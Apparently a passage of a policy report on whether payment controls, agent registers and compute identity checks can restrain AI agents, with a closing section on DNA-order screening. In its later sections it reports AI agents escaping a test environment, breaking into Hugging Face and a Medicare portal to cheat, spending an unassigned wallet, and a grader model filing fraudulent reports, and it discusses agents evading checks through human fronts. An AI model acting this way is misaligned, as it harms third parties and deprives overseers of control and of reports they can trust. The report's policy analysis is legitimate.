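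| A private key held by the agent | Nobody | Nothing, unless the wallet's software adds limits | An issuer, if the money is in its stablecoin |

The last method differs from the others because whoever has the key controls the money. In *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), Algithami calls the key a bearer asset rather than a permission that someone can revoke. An owner who gives an agent the only key to a wallet cannot take the money back.

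*Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 ways of authorizing a cryptocurrency payment, using copies of the code behind real payment systems. Across 31,800 trials, x402's usual method always enforced the recipient, amount and expiry date in the signed permission. But it did not tie the payment to a particular order, so a payment for one order could pass as payment for another at the same price. Another common method, which gives a chosen party unlimited access to the wallet's coins, enforced none of these limits.

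An x402 facilitator that refused to serve an agent would inconvenience it without stopping the payment. The researchers sampled 26,653 stablecoin payments on Coinbase's Base network. Registered facilitators had submitted almost 98% of the payments the researchers could decode, but in 98.7% of the sample, anyone holding the signed permission could have submitted it.

Jiang and colleagues checked x402, AP2 and two similar systems for gaps between what a user authorizes and what happens, and found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies. Each step of a purchase can be valid even when the purchase as a whole departs from the user's instructions.

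Fixing these gaps would protect users from agents that make mistakes or are manipulated. It would do little to stop a user who wants the agent to commit fraud, since that user can authorize whatever the agent needs. In that case, the record of who is responsible matters more than the spending limit, and such records are still poor. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, finds that most standards treat an agent as software rather than as a user. They can identify the program making a request, but not who should answer for it.

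### Denton's plan for agents' wallets

Denton, who works in the Bank of England's payments operations, suggests five kinds of control in his September 2025 post. Governments could require people to register any wallet that an agent controls. They could also limit the number, value or purpose of the agent's payments. Payment companies could control more tightly how software connects to their systems, and flag unusual payments for someone to review. In a high-risk situation, an authority could use powers prepared in advance to deny agents service.

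The result would be a two-tier financial system in which people could spend as freely as they do now and agents had less freedom. The central bank might hold the emergency powers while consumer regulators ran the register, or a new authority could do both. These are Denton's own views, not the Bank's policy.

Denton gives the example of a Washington Post journalist's OpenAI agent, which spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. A monthly cap would probably not have stopped the purchase, because $31 is a small sum, and neither would a rule restricting the agent to groceries. The journalist needed a rule requiring approval for every purchase.

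Caps would do more to slow an agent's growth than to shut the agent down. MiniMax says its M2.5 model costs $1 an hour to run, so an agent working continuously would spend about $730 a month, which is within a cap of $1,000 a month per wallet. But 100 copies would spend $73,000 a month and need at least 73 registered wallets, and a register could reveal that one person owned them all.

Denton also likes that governments could relax these controls if fears about agents proved exaggerated. That may be difficult, because payment companies might keep refusing agents after a regulator had stopped asking them to. Banks were still refusing to handle Banco Delta Asia's money after the United States had agreed to release it.

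### How much can an agent do without money?

Denton's argument depends on the claim that AI systems without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale", at least in today's economy. An agent with money can hire people, advertise and rent computers to run copies of itself, all of which would be much harder without money.

But an agent can do serious harm while somebody else pays. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, describes one case in *On the Loose*, a 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses in the company's testing environment, reached the internet and got into the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company, without any human's knowledge or approval. The agents ran on OpenAI's own machines the whole time, so they did not have to pay for computing, and freezing a wallet would not have stopped them.

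Thefts of computing can also be substantial, as the theft of $600,000 in credits from METR showed. An agent working for a criminal doesn't need its own wallet if the criminal pays the bills.

The claim is more convincing if "scale" means lasting growth without an owner. The Hugging Face intruders depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off, and a thief's access lasts only until the victim notices. An agent that wanted to keep thousands of copies running for years would have to keep stealing access or start paying for it. Denying it money would make this kind of growth harder, but would not prevent a one-off damaging attack.

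### Should governments ban ownerless agents or register them?

Ball thinks that self-sovereign agents are inevitable. The abilities an agent needs to survive alone, such as handling long tasks and adapting to setbacks, also make it useful to customers, so companies will keep developing those abilities. Some people, a few of them well funded, have told Ball that they intend to release such agents. The only natural limit he sees on their number is that each has to find and pay for enough computing power.

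Ball expects many agents to compete for freelance work until it pays little more than their running costs, and he expects some to then turn to crime because it pays better. He argues that a full ban, which he compares to the war on drugs, would make this worse because it would close the lawful economy even to agents that would otherwise behave well.

Ball would instead give every agent a permanent identifier, much as an American child receives a Social Security number. An agent working for someone would have to be traceable to that person. If an agent without an owner committed crimes, authorities could use its identifier to blacklist it and freeze its assets, while law-abiding agents could carry on trading. He would still keep ownerless agents from doing certain things, such as buying houses or operating bulldozers.

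An agent's incentive to obey the law depends on how much it has to lose. Suppose a lawful agent has saved $5,000 and makes a surplus of $100 a week. If blacklisting would cost it those savings and a year's surplus, it has $10,200 to lose. Crime that paid an extra $300 a week but carried a 5% weekly risk of blacklisting would not be worthwhile, because the expected weekly loss of $510 exceeds the gain. Under a full ban, the agent would have no lawful income to protect.

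But Ball's own forecast weakens this argument. If competition leaves agents with almost no surplus and savings of only $500, the expected loss from the same crime is $25 a week, and the crime is easily profitable. Access to lawful work is a strong incentive only if the work is profitable. The argument also assumes that agents will weigh future losses this way, and a badly trained agent may not.

The comparison with drugs is also imperfect. Drug users have no lawful way to buy what they want, so under a ban they buy from criminals. But someone who wants a report written can hire an agent that has an owner. A ban on ownerless agents would therefore leave most of their honest customers with a good substitute, and might shrink the trade more than drug laws have shrunk the drug trade.

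Ball also considers identifying agents by the model they run on, so that crimes by some agents could get every agent using the same model blacklisted. This might encourage AI systems that help develop new models to make their successors behave. It would also cut off many agents that had done nothing wrong. Ball presents the idea mainly as a thought experiment.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal, describes how such a register might work. An agent taking economically significant actions would need to belong to a registered entity, called an A-corp, and to show its credentials when it did business. The seller would see the A-corp's identity, and investigators could learn which person was behind it. Businesses that failed to check credentials might share liability for any harm, and unregistered agents would lose access to lawful finance.

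An agent can avoid the register by pretending to be a person. Shops have no reliable way to tell, so penalties may not prevent this. Ball accepts that human users would need unique identifiers too, a much larger project than registering agents. He says nobody is close to building such a system and doubts that the US government could.

### When the agent holds cryptocurrency

In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2026), Marino and Juels argue that agents with cryptocurrency are more dangerous than agents with bank accounts because no authority controls the network, nobody can reverse a payment, addresses do not reveal their owners' names, and smart contracts (programs stored on a blockchain) let strangers trade without trusting each other.

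They imagine someone telling an agent to increase its holdings. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, which nobody can delete. Investigators may be unable to connect the scheme to the agent, and the contract can keep attracting victims after the agent is gone. The agent could also use smart contracts to buy services, because the contract guarantees payment and suppliers don't need to know who or what is buying.

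Stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, as Tether and Circle did within an hour of the Binance theft. Marino and Juels acknowledge that issuers have this power, but elsewhere they overstate their case by writing that authorities can never freeze accounts or halt transactions. That claim is broadly true of bitcoin. They also accept that exchanges can identify customers who convert cryptocurrency to ordinary money, but they worry that agents will learn to avoid strict exchanges, or will need exchanges less as more sellers accept stablecoins.

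Denton argues that even an agent with cryptocurrency will usually need to convert some of it, because most hiring and purchasing still involves the regulated financial system. He also expects large exchanges and stablecoin issuers to become the hubs of any cryptocurrency network, however decentralized its design. The growth of stablecoin payments weakens his first point but supports the second, since the agents making these payments depend on a few issuers.

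Marino and Juels suggest several precautions, most of which have to be in place before an agent gets any money. Developers could test how an agent behaves with cryptocurrency, limit its spending and require a second signature on its payments. Stablecoin issuers could ask for proof of human approval when a payment looks unusual. Human approval would help only if people examined the payments, and Marino and Juels warn that an agent might trick them into approving without looking.

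A wallet lets an AI agent pay without waiting for a person to approve each transaction, but Allen and colleagues dispute the common claim that it makes the agent autonomous. They distinguish an agent's ability to make its own decisions from its ability to resist being shut down, and a wallet adds to neither. Software can also make payments from a bank account without a person approving each one. Whoever runs the agent's server can still turn the agent off, however much cryptocurrency it holds.

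An agent that loses access to its wallet can keep running until its next bill is due, so shutting down its server is usually the faster way to stop harmful activity. Cutting off the wallet matters more for preventing the agent from renting another server.

The law is also unsettled. Since 2013, US rules have treated businesses that exchange or issue cryptocurrency as money transmitters, but not people who merely use it. An agent that spends from its own wallet seems to count as a user. Allen and colleagues find it unclear whom the authorities could hold responsible if no human directs its payments.

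### Identity checks for buyers of computing power

An identity check would make it much harder for an AI agent to replace a lost server. Allen and colleagues cite a test in which AI models could do many of the steps needed to copy themselves to outside computers, such as renting servers, but struggled with identity verification, one of the few obstacles that stopped them. Models have improved since then, so this obstacle may now be smaller.

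The United States does not yet have a general rule requiring such checks. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and make sure that foreign resellers did the same, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. The rule would also let the department restrict or ban service to particular foreign customers. It was still not final in 2026, according to *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post by the identity-verification company VOVE ID. The post also says that the department has made customer checks a condition of export licences for advanced AI chips.

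Congress has been considering two other measures:

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department control foreign use of American chips through the cloud, as it controls exports of the chips | Passed the House on 12 January 2026 and went to the Senate |
| Cloud Security Act | Let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries | Introduced in the House on 26 June 2026 |

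The first bill matters because, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Commerce Department has said since 2009 that its powers over exports do not cover cloud services. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects that cloud companies would have to verify customers to comply with the bill. In June, the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

Both bills are mainly about China. MyChesCo's *Senators Target Cloud Loophole as AI and Chip Security Risks Mount* reports that the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act also mentions AI systems designed to evade human oversight among the dangers it is meant to prevent. But an agent renting a server through an American's account would probably fall outside rules for foreign customers.

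Rules aimed at large buyers could miss agents too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to monitor AI computing, describes a proposal for cloud companies to count each customer's use of chips and warn when that use nears a legal threshold. The review notes that a customer can divide its work among several companies or countries, so that each company sees only its own part.

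Suppose the threshold is 10,000 chip-hours a month and each copy of an agent needs one chip. A single copy uses about 730 chip-hours a month. One hundred copies use 73,000, but if they are spread evenly over ten companies, each company sees only 7,300. To catch them, the companies would have to compare customer records or check the identity of people who rent much smaller amounts.

Ball thinks nobody should be able to buy large-scale computing anonymously. A rule limited to large purchases would spare students and small businesses, but it would also miss individual agents. It would therefore work best against groups of agent copies large enough to need a lot of computing from one supplier.

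### Human fronts and foreign hosts

An agent that cannot pass an identity check can ask a person to pass it. That person might open a cloud account and register a wallet in return for a monthly fee. The person's real documents would satisfy the checks, as they do when a money mule opens a bank account.

Fronts for agents may be easier to recruit than money mules. A mule ends up in debt once the victim complains, but an agent that earns its money lawfully has no victim, so its front may never face a complaint. A register of agents would change this only if fronts were liable for what their agents did. It would also need to limit how many agents one person could register, or a single front could serve hundreds.

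Even so, an agent that needs a front has to find a person, persuade or pay them, and rely on them not to keep the money. The front is also someone investigators can question.

Agents could avoid the checks more cheaply by using services that take cryptocurrency without asking for identification. Some sell access to AI models, and Allen and colleagues describe networks through which people rent out their own graphics chips, sometimes for much less than a cloud company charges. If only ordinary cloud companies had to check customers, agents would have an obvious reason to switch to these services. The same rules would have to cover both, but a network of individual owners is harder to inspect than a few large companies.

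Some governments will not cooperate, and an agent needs only one willing host. But a host abroad may still want payment in dollars or a dollar stablecoin, and the United States can put pressure on the companies that handle those. If most countries made hosts check their customers, ownerless agents would gather at the few hosts that did not. Those hosts would be easier to spot, and sanctions against them would affect many agents at once. After police seized the exchange Garantex, its customers soon had a replacement, so such pressure might have to continue for years.

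### The cost to honest users

Rules for agents will mostly burden people who use agents for shopping and office work. Denton recognizes that a person's payments and an agent's will become harder to tell apart. If someone asks an assistant to reorder printer ink, the purchase would count as an agent's under a strict register, and the person might have to register a wallet to save a few minutes.

Requiring human approval would be only a small inconvenience to shoppers for now. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that many consumers still want to make the final click themselves. But x402 payments, at 29 a second, are too frequent for people to approve one by one, so they would need spending limits set in advance.

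Reviewing suspicious payments would also be expensive at high volume. If a monitoring system wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the 75 million payments that x402 reported, reviewers would have 75,000 false alarms a month. At ten minutes each, that is 12,500 hours of work, or about 78 full-time jobs. Many of the payments may be worth only a few cents, so companies might find it cheaper to block suspicious customers than to investigate them.

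Privacy is harder to protect than convenience. An A-corp credential could hide a person's name from shops, but the register would still link the person to what their agent bought. Ball wants people to be able to speak anonymously online, even if they cannot rent large amounts of computing anonymously. One way to allow this is to let people prove they are human without giving their names, though someone would still have to issue the proof and decide what to do about people without documents.

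## Which AI-enabled harms need no payment to the attacker?

Payment controls do little against people who want to destroy, spy, harass or spread propaganda, because these people don't need money from the victim. Payment controls also do little about AI agents that cause damage by accident. But some of these harms require buying something, and the seller may be able to refuse the sale if the item is scarce or traceable.

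| Harm | Must the offender receive money? | Must the offender buy something scarce or traceable? |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | Yes | Rarely |
| Commercial sale of fake nude images | Yes | Rarely |
| An AI agent that supports itself | Yes, unless it steals what it needs | Yes, computing power |
| Sabotage by a state | No | Rarely |
| Espionage by a state | No | Sometimes, such as access to the best AI models |
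| Political manipulation | No | Sometimes, such as advertising or verified accounts |
| Harassment with images made at home | No | No |
| Terrorism with everyday objects | No | No |
| Terrorism with restricted chemicals or synthetic DNA | No | Yes |
| An accident by an AI company's own agent | No | No |

### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017 a program called NotPetya began spreading from Ukraine, encrypting files and demanding a ransom in bitcoin. It looked like a new version of Petya, a ransomware program from the year before. Victims were supposed to pay and then email the attackers to get a key. But the email provider, Posteo, blocked the attackers' account, and a message that Fortune (2017) sent to the address bounced.

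Even if the address had worked, paying probably would not have helped. CISA's *Petya Ransomware*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, explains that the program gave each victim an identification code that had no apparent connection to the key for that victim's files. So the attackers may have had no way to tell which key a paying victim needed. The security companies Kaspersky Lab and Comae concluded that NotPetya was really a wiper, a program meant to destroy data.

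Britain and the United States blamed Russia in February 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that Russia denied it and pointed out that Russian computers were infected too. In October 2020 an American grand jury indicted six Russian military intelligence officers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, the officers' attacks cost three victims alone nearly $1 billion, and the officers also tried to disrupt the 2017 French elections and the 2018 Winter Olympics.

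CyberScoop reported estimates that NotPetya cost up to $10 billion worldwide. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identifies eight large listed companies that the attack hit directly. The companies' reported costs total about $1.8 billion, including $670 million at the drug company Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk. Their customers lost an estimated $7.3 billion more because they could not get goods and services they needed. These figures leave out companies in Ukraine, which the attack hit hardest, as well as hospitals and government agencies.

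TechSpot reported an early count of 29 payments to the attackers, totalling $7,497, or about 75 cents for every $1 million of damage. Even if the final total was ten times higher, no government would have run the operation for the money.

Posteo in effect imposed a payment control when it closed the attackers' email account, which gave victims a good reason not to pay. NotPetya kept spreading because it did not depend on anyone paying. A law against paying ransoms would have saved victims a few thousand dollars, but it would not have discouraged the next attack, because the attackers wanted to paralyse Ukrainian banks, businesses and government offices.

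The attackers needed to buy little that a seller could have refused them. One of their main tools was code that the US National Security Agency had developed and another group had leaked two months earlier. The way victims had set up their computers limited the damage. The advertising company WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because its systems were not fully connected to each other, while Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers.

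### Spying for a government

A government that spies on another country pays its hackers from its own budget. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organizations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. If so, AI is already reducing the labour that espionage requires, and no cash-out stage limits how much more spying a government can do.

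Some state hackers work for profit. US prosecutors alleged in March 2025 that i-Soon, a Chinese contractor, charged government agencies about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into. But a Chinese agency can pay a Chinese company in yuan through a Chinese bank, without involving a foreign bank or card network. Sanctions may make it harder for the contractor to spend the money abroad.

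Anthropic responded to the 2025 campaign by closing the hackers' accounts. A government can avoid this by running a downloadable model on its own computers, though that model may be weaker.

### Propaganda and harassment

Political manipulation can involve purchases, but they may matter less than the material people spread for free. Facebook told Congress in 2017 that a Russian organization had spent about $100,000 on advertisements around the 2016 US election. About 11.4 million Americans saw at least one of them, while unpaid posts from the same organization may have reached 126 million. Blocking the organization's payments would have stopped the advertisements but not the unpaid posts, which accounted for most of its audience.

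AI reduces the work involved, since a model can write the posts and answer the replies. The accounts that publish them may still cost money, because many social media sites ask new users to verify a phone number. Cambridge University researchers who track the price of fake verifications found in 2025 that one cost about $0.26 on average for an American number and $4.93 for a Japanese one. At those prices, 10,000 accounts would cost $2,600 with American numbers or $49,300 with Japanese ones. Stricter rules on who can get a phone number may explain part of the difference. Even the higher price would not deter a government, but it could deter a small campaign group.

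Someone who uses a free model at home to make fake sexual images of a classmate may not need to buy anything. Pressure on the commercial sellers discussed earlier could push a few determined users to make images themselves, though many others would probably give up.

When people make these images at home, the law has to target whoever makes or shares them and the sites where they appear. Since May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required online platforms in the United States to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. This requirement helps only after someone has published the image, and it does not cover copies in private messages.

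### Terrorism on a small budget

Most jihadist plots in western Europe have been cheap enough for the plotters to fund on their own. *The Financing of Jihadi Terrorist Cells in Europe* (2015), by Emilie Oftedal of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, examined 40 cells that planned attacks there between 1994 and 2013 and estimated that about three-quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000. Most of the cells raised at least some of their own money, commonly from wages and savings, and about half were entirely self-financed. Only about a quarter received money from an international terrorist organization.

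Such amounts are very hard to notice. If four people split an $8,000 cost over five months, each spends $400 a month, which could easily be rent or a car payment. The 2005 London bombings, which killed 52 people, cost less than £8,000, according to the British government's official account.

Oftedal's data end before the wave of vehicle and knife attacks that began in Europe in the mid-2010s, and such attacks can cost even less. The Financial Action Task Force's 2025 update on terrorist financing also describes individuals and small cells paying for attacks from wages, savings, loans and petty crime, but gives no newer cost estimate comparable to Oftedal's. Her figures cover only jihadists, so they may not apply to other movements.

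Large organizations, unlike lone attackers, have to pay fighters, trainers and propagandists for years. Cutting off their money can weaken them even if it cannot stop an individual supporter with a kitchen knife. Payment records also help the police find accomplices after an attack.

AI could help an attacker with planning or technical knowledge without creating any new payment that a bank could notice. If the plan requires an unusual material, the attacker still has to obtain it. EU rules already forbid shops to sell the general public certain chemicals that can be used in explosives, and require sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. A shop assistant who knows what the product can be used for is more likely to notice a worrying purchase than a bank that sees only the amount.

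### Agents that wanted a good score

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's networks to cheat on a test of hacking ability, because Hugging Face held a set of answers to the test (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had given the agents the test and had deliberately removed or reduced some of their usual safety limits.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an AI agent and reported it to the police, without knowing whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help examine what happened, and METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026).

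Ball notes in Hyperdimensional that the agents did not try to copy themselves or find other computers to run on. Identity checks for buyers of computing power would therefore not have affected them.

An earlier incident took much longer to come to light. On 19 June an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline from documents released to parliament:

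| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieved public and non-public data from the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident during a review of past tests and training |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff saw the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed that the portal had a weakness |

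OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient-level records, personal information or passwords, or deleted anything. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian government disclosed the breach on 24 September and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticized OpenAI's response.

OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency, even though the agent was OpenAI's own. A bank could not have given an earlier warning, because there was no payment to examine.

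One of OpenAI's other incidents did involve money. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a test on 26 June in which a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the funds to complete its task. The model's written reasoning included doubt about whether it had permission, followed by a description of the money as "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

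That case shows a gap in plans, such as Denton's, to register or limit agents' wallets. The wallet did not belong to the agent, so its owner would have had no reason to register it or limit it as an agent's wallet. A general spending limit or a required second signature might have stopped the payment, but someone who leaves a wallet open to strangers has probably not set up either.

OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued that cheating may have earned the agents higher scores in earlier training because automated graders failed to notice it. If he is right, better grading would remove the agents' reward for cheating, roughly as payment controls remove criminals' profit. OpenAI says it has improved its grading, extended its monitoring and blocked models from the live internet during training and testing.

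Grading will be hard to improve if the graders are unreliable too. In the most recent of the 19 incidents, on 6 October, an AI model OpenAI was using as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

### Checking who buys synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely order DNA from companies that make it to a requested sequence. A terrorist might try to order the DNA of a dangerous virus from them. The company can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check whether the buyer has a legitimate reason for the order. Ball argues that nobody should be able to order DNA anonymously.

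This resembles a payment chokepoint because many users depend on a few specialist suppliers, and a supplier can refuse a customer before any harm occurs. It could become more important as AI improves. If AI gives more people the knowledge to misuse biology, a lack of materials and laboratory skills will become a larger part of what stops them, much as a shortage of money mules limits thieves who have plenty of passwords.

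A DNA company sees exactly what a customer ordered, while a bank sees only that the customer paid a biology company $500. But a bank can sometimes recall a payment, and a DNA company cannot undo what someone has done with a delivery. The DNA company also has less financial reason to be careful. An acquiring bank loses money when a merchant cheats customers and disappears, whereas a DNA company that screens carefully pays for the checks and may lose sales, while most of the benefit goes to the public.

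A buyer check also has to be far more reliable than a payment control. If banks miss 5% of mule accounts, thieves can still move only a small part of what they steal, but a terrorist may need only one successful order. Suppose each DNA company catches 95% of dangerous orders and a buyer can try 14 companies. If the companies check independently and do not share information, the chance that at least one ships the order is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. If the first refusal alerts all the others, the chance falls to 5%.

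Real checks have been much weaker than that. In an FBI-approved test in 2023, researchers at MIT placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies shipped them. AI can also design proteins that work like a known toxin but have a different sequence, and Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that some of these designs got past screening software. After updates, the software caught, on average, about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

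The law has been slow to require these checks. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screened their orders and customers. Privately funded buyers could still use companies that did not. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a Senate bill from early 2026, would legally require American sellers to screen orders and customers, whoever the customer is.

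Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. National rules will leave a gap as long as a buyer can order from a country without them. Laboratories can also buy machines to make their own DNA, so a rule that covers only mail-order DNA would miss what they make. The machine's seller can check the buyer but may never see what the buyer makes unless the machine screens each sequence.
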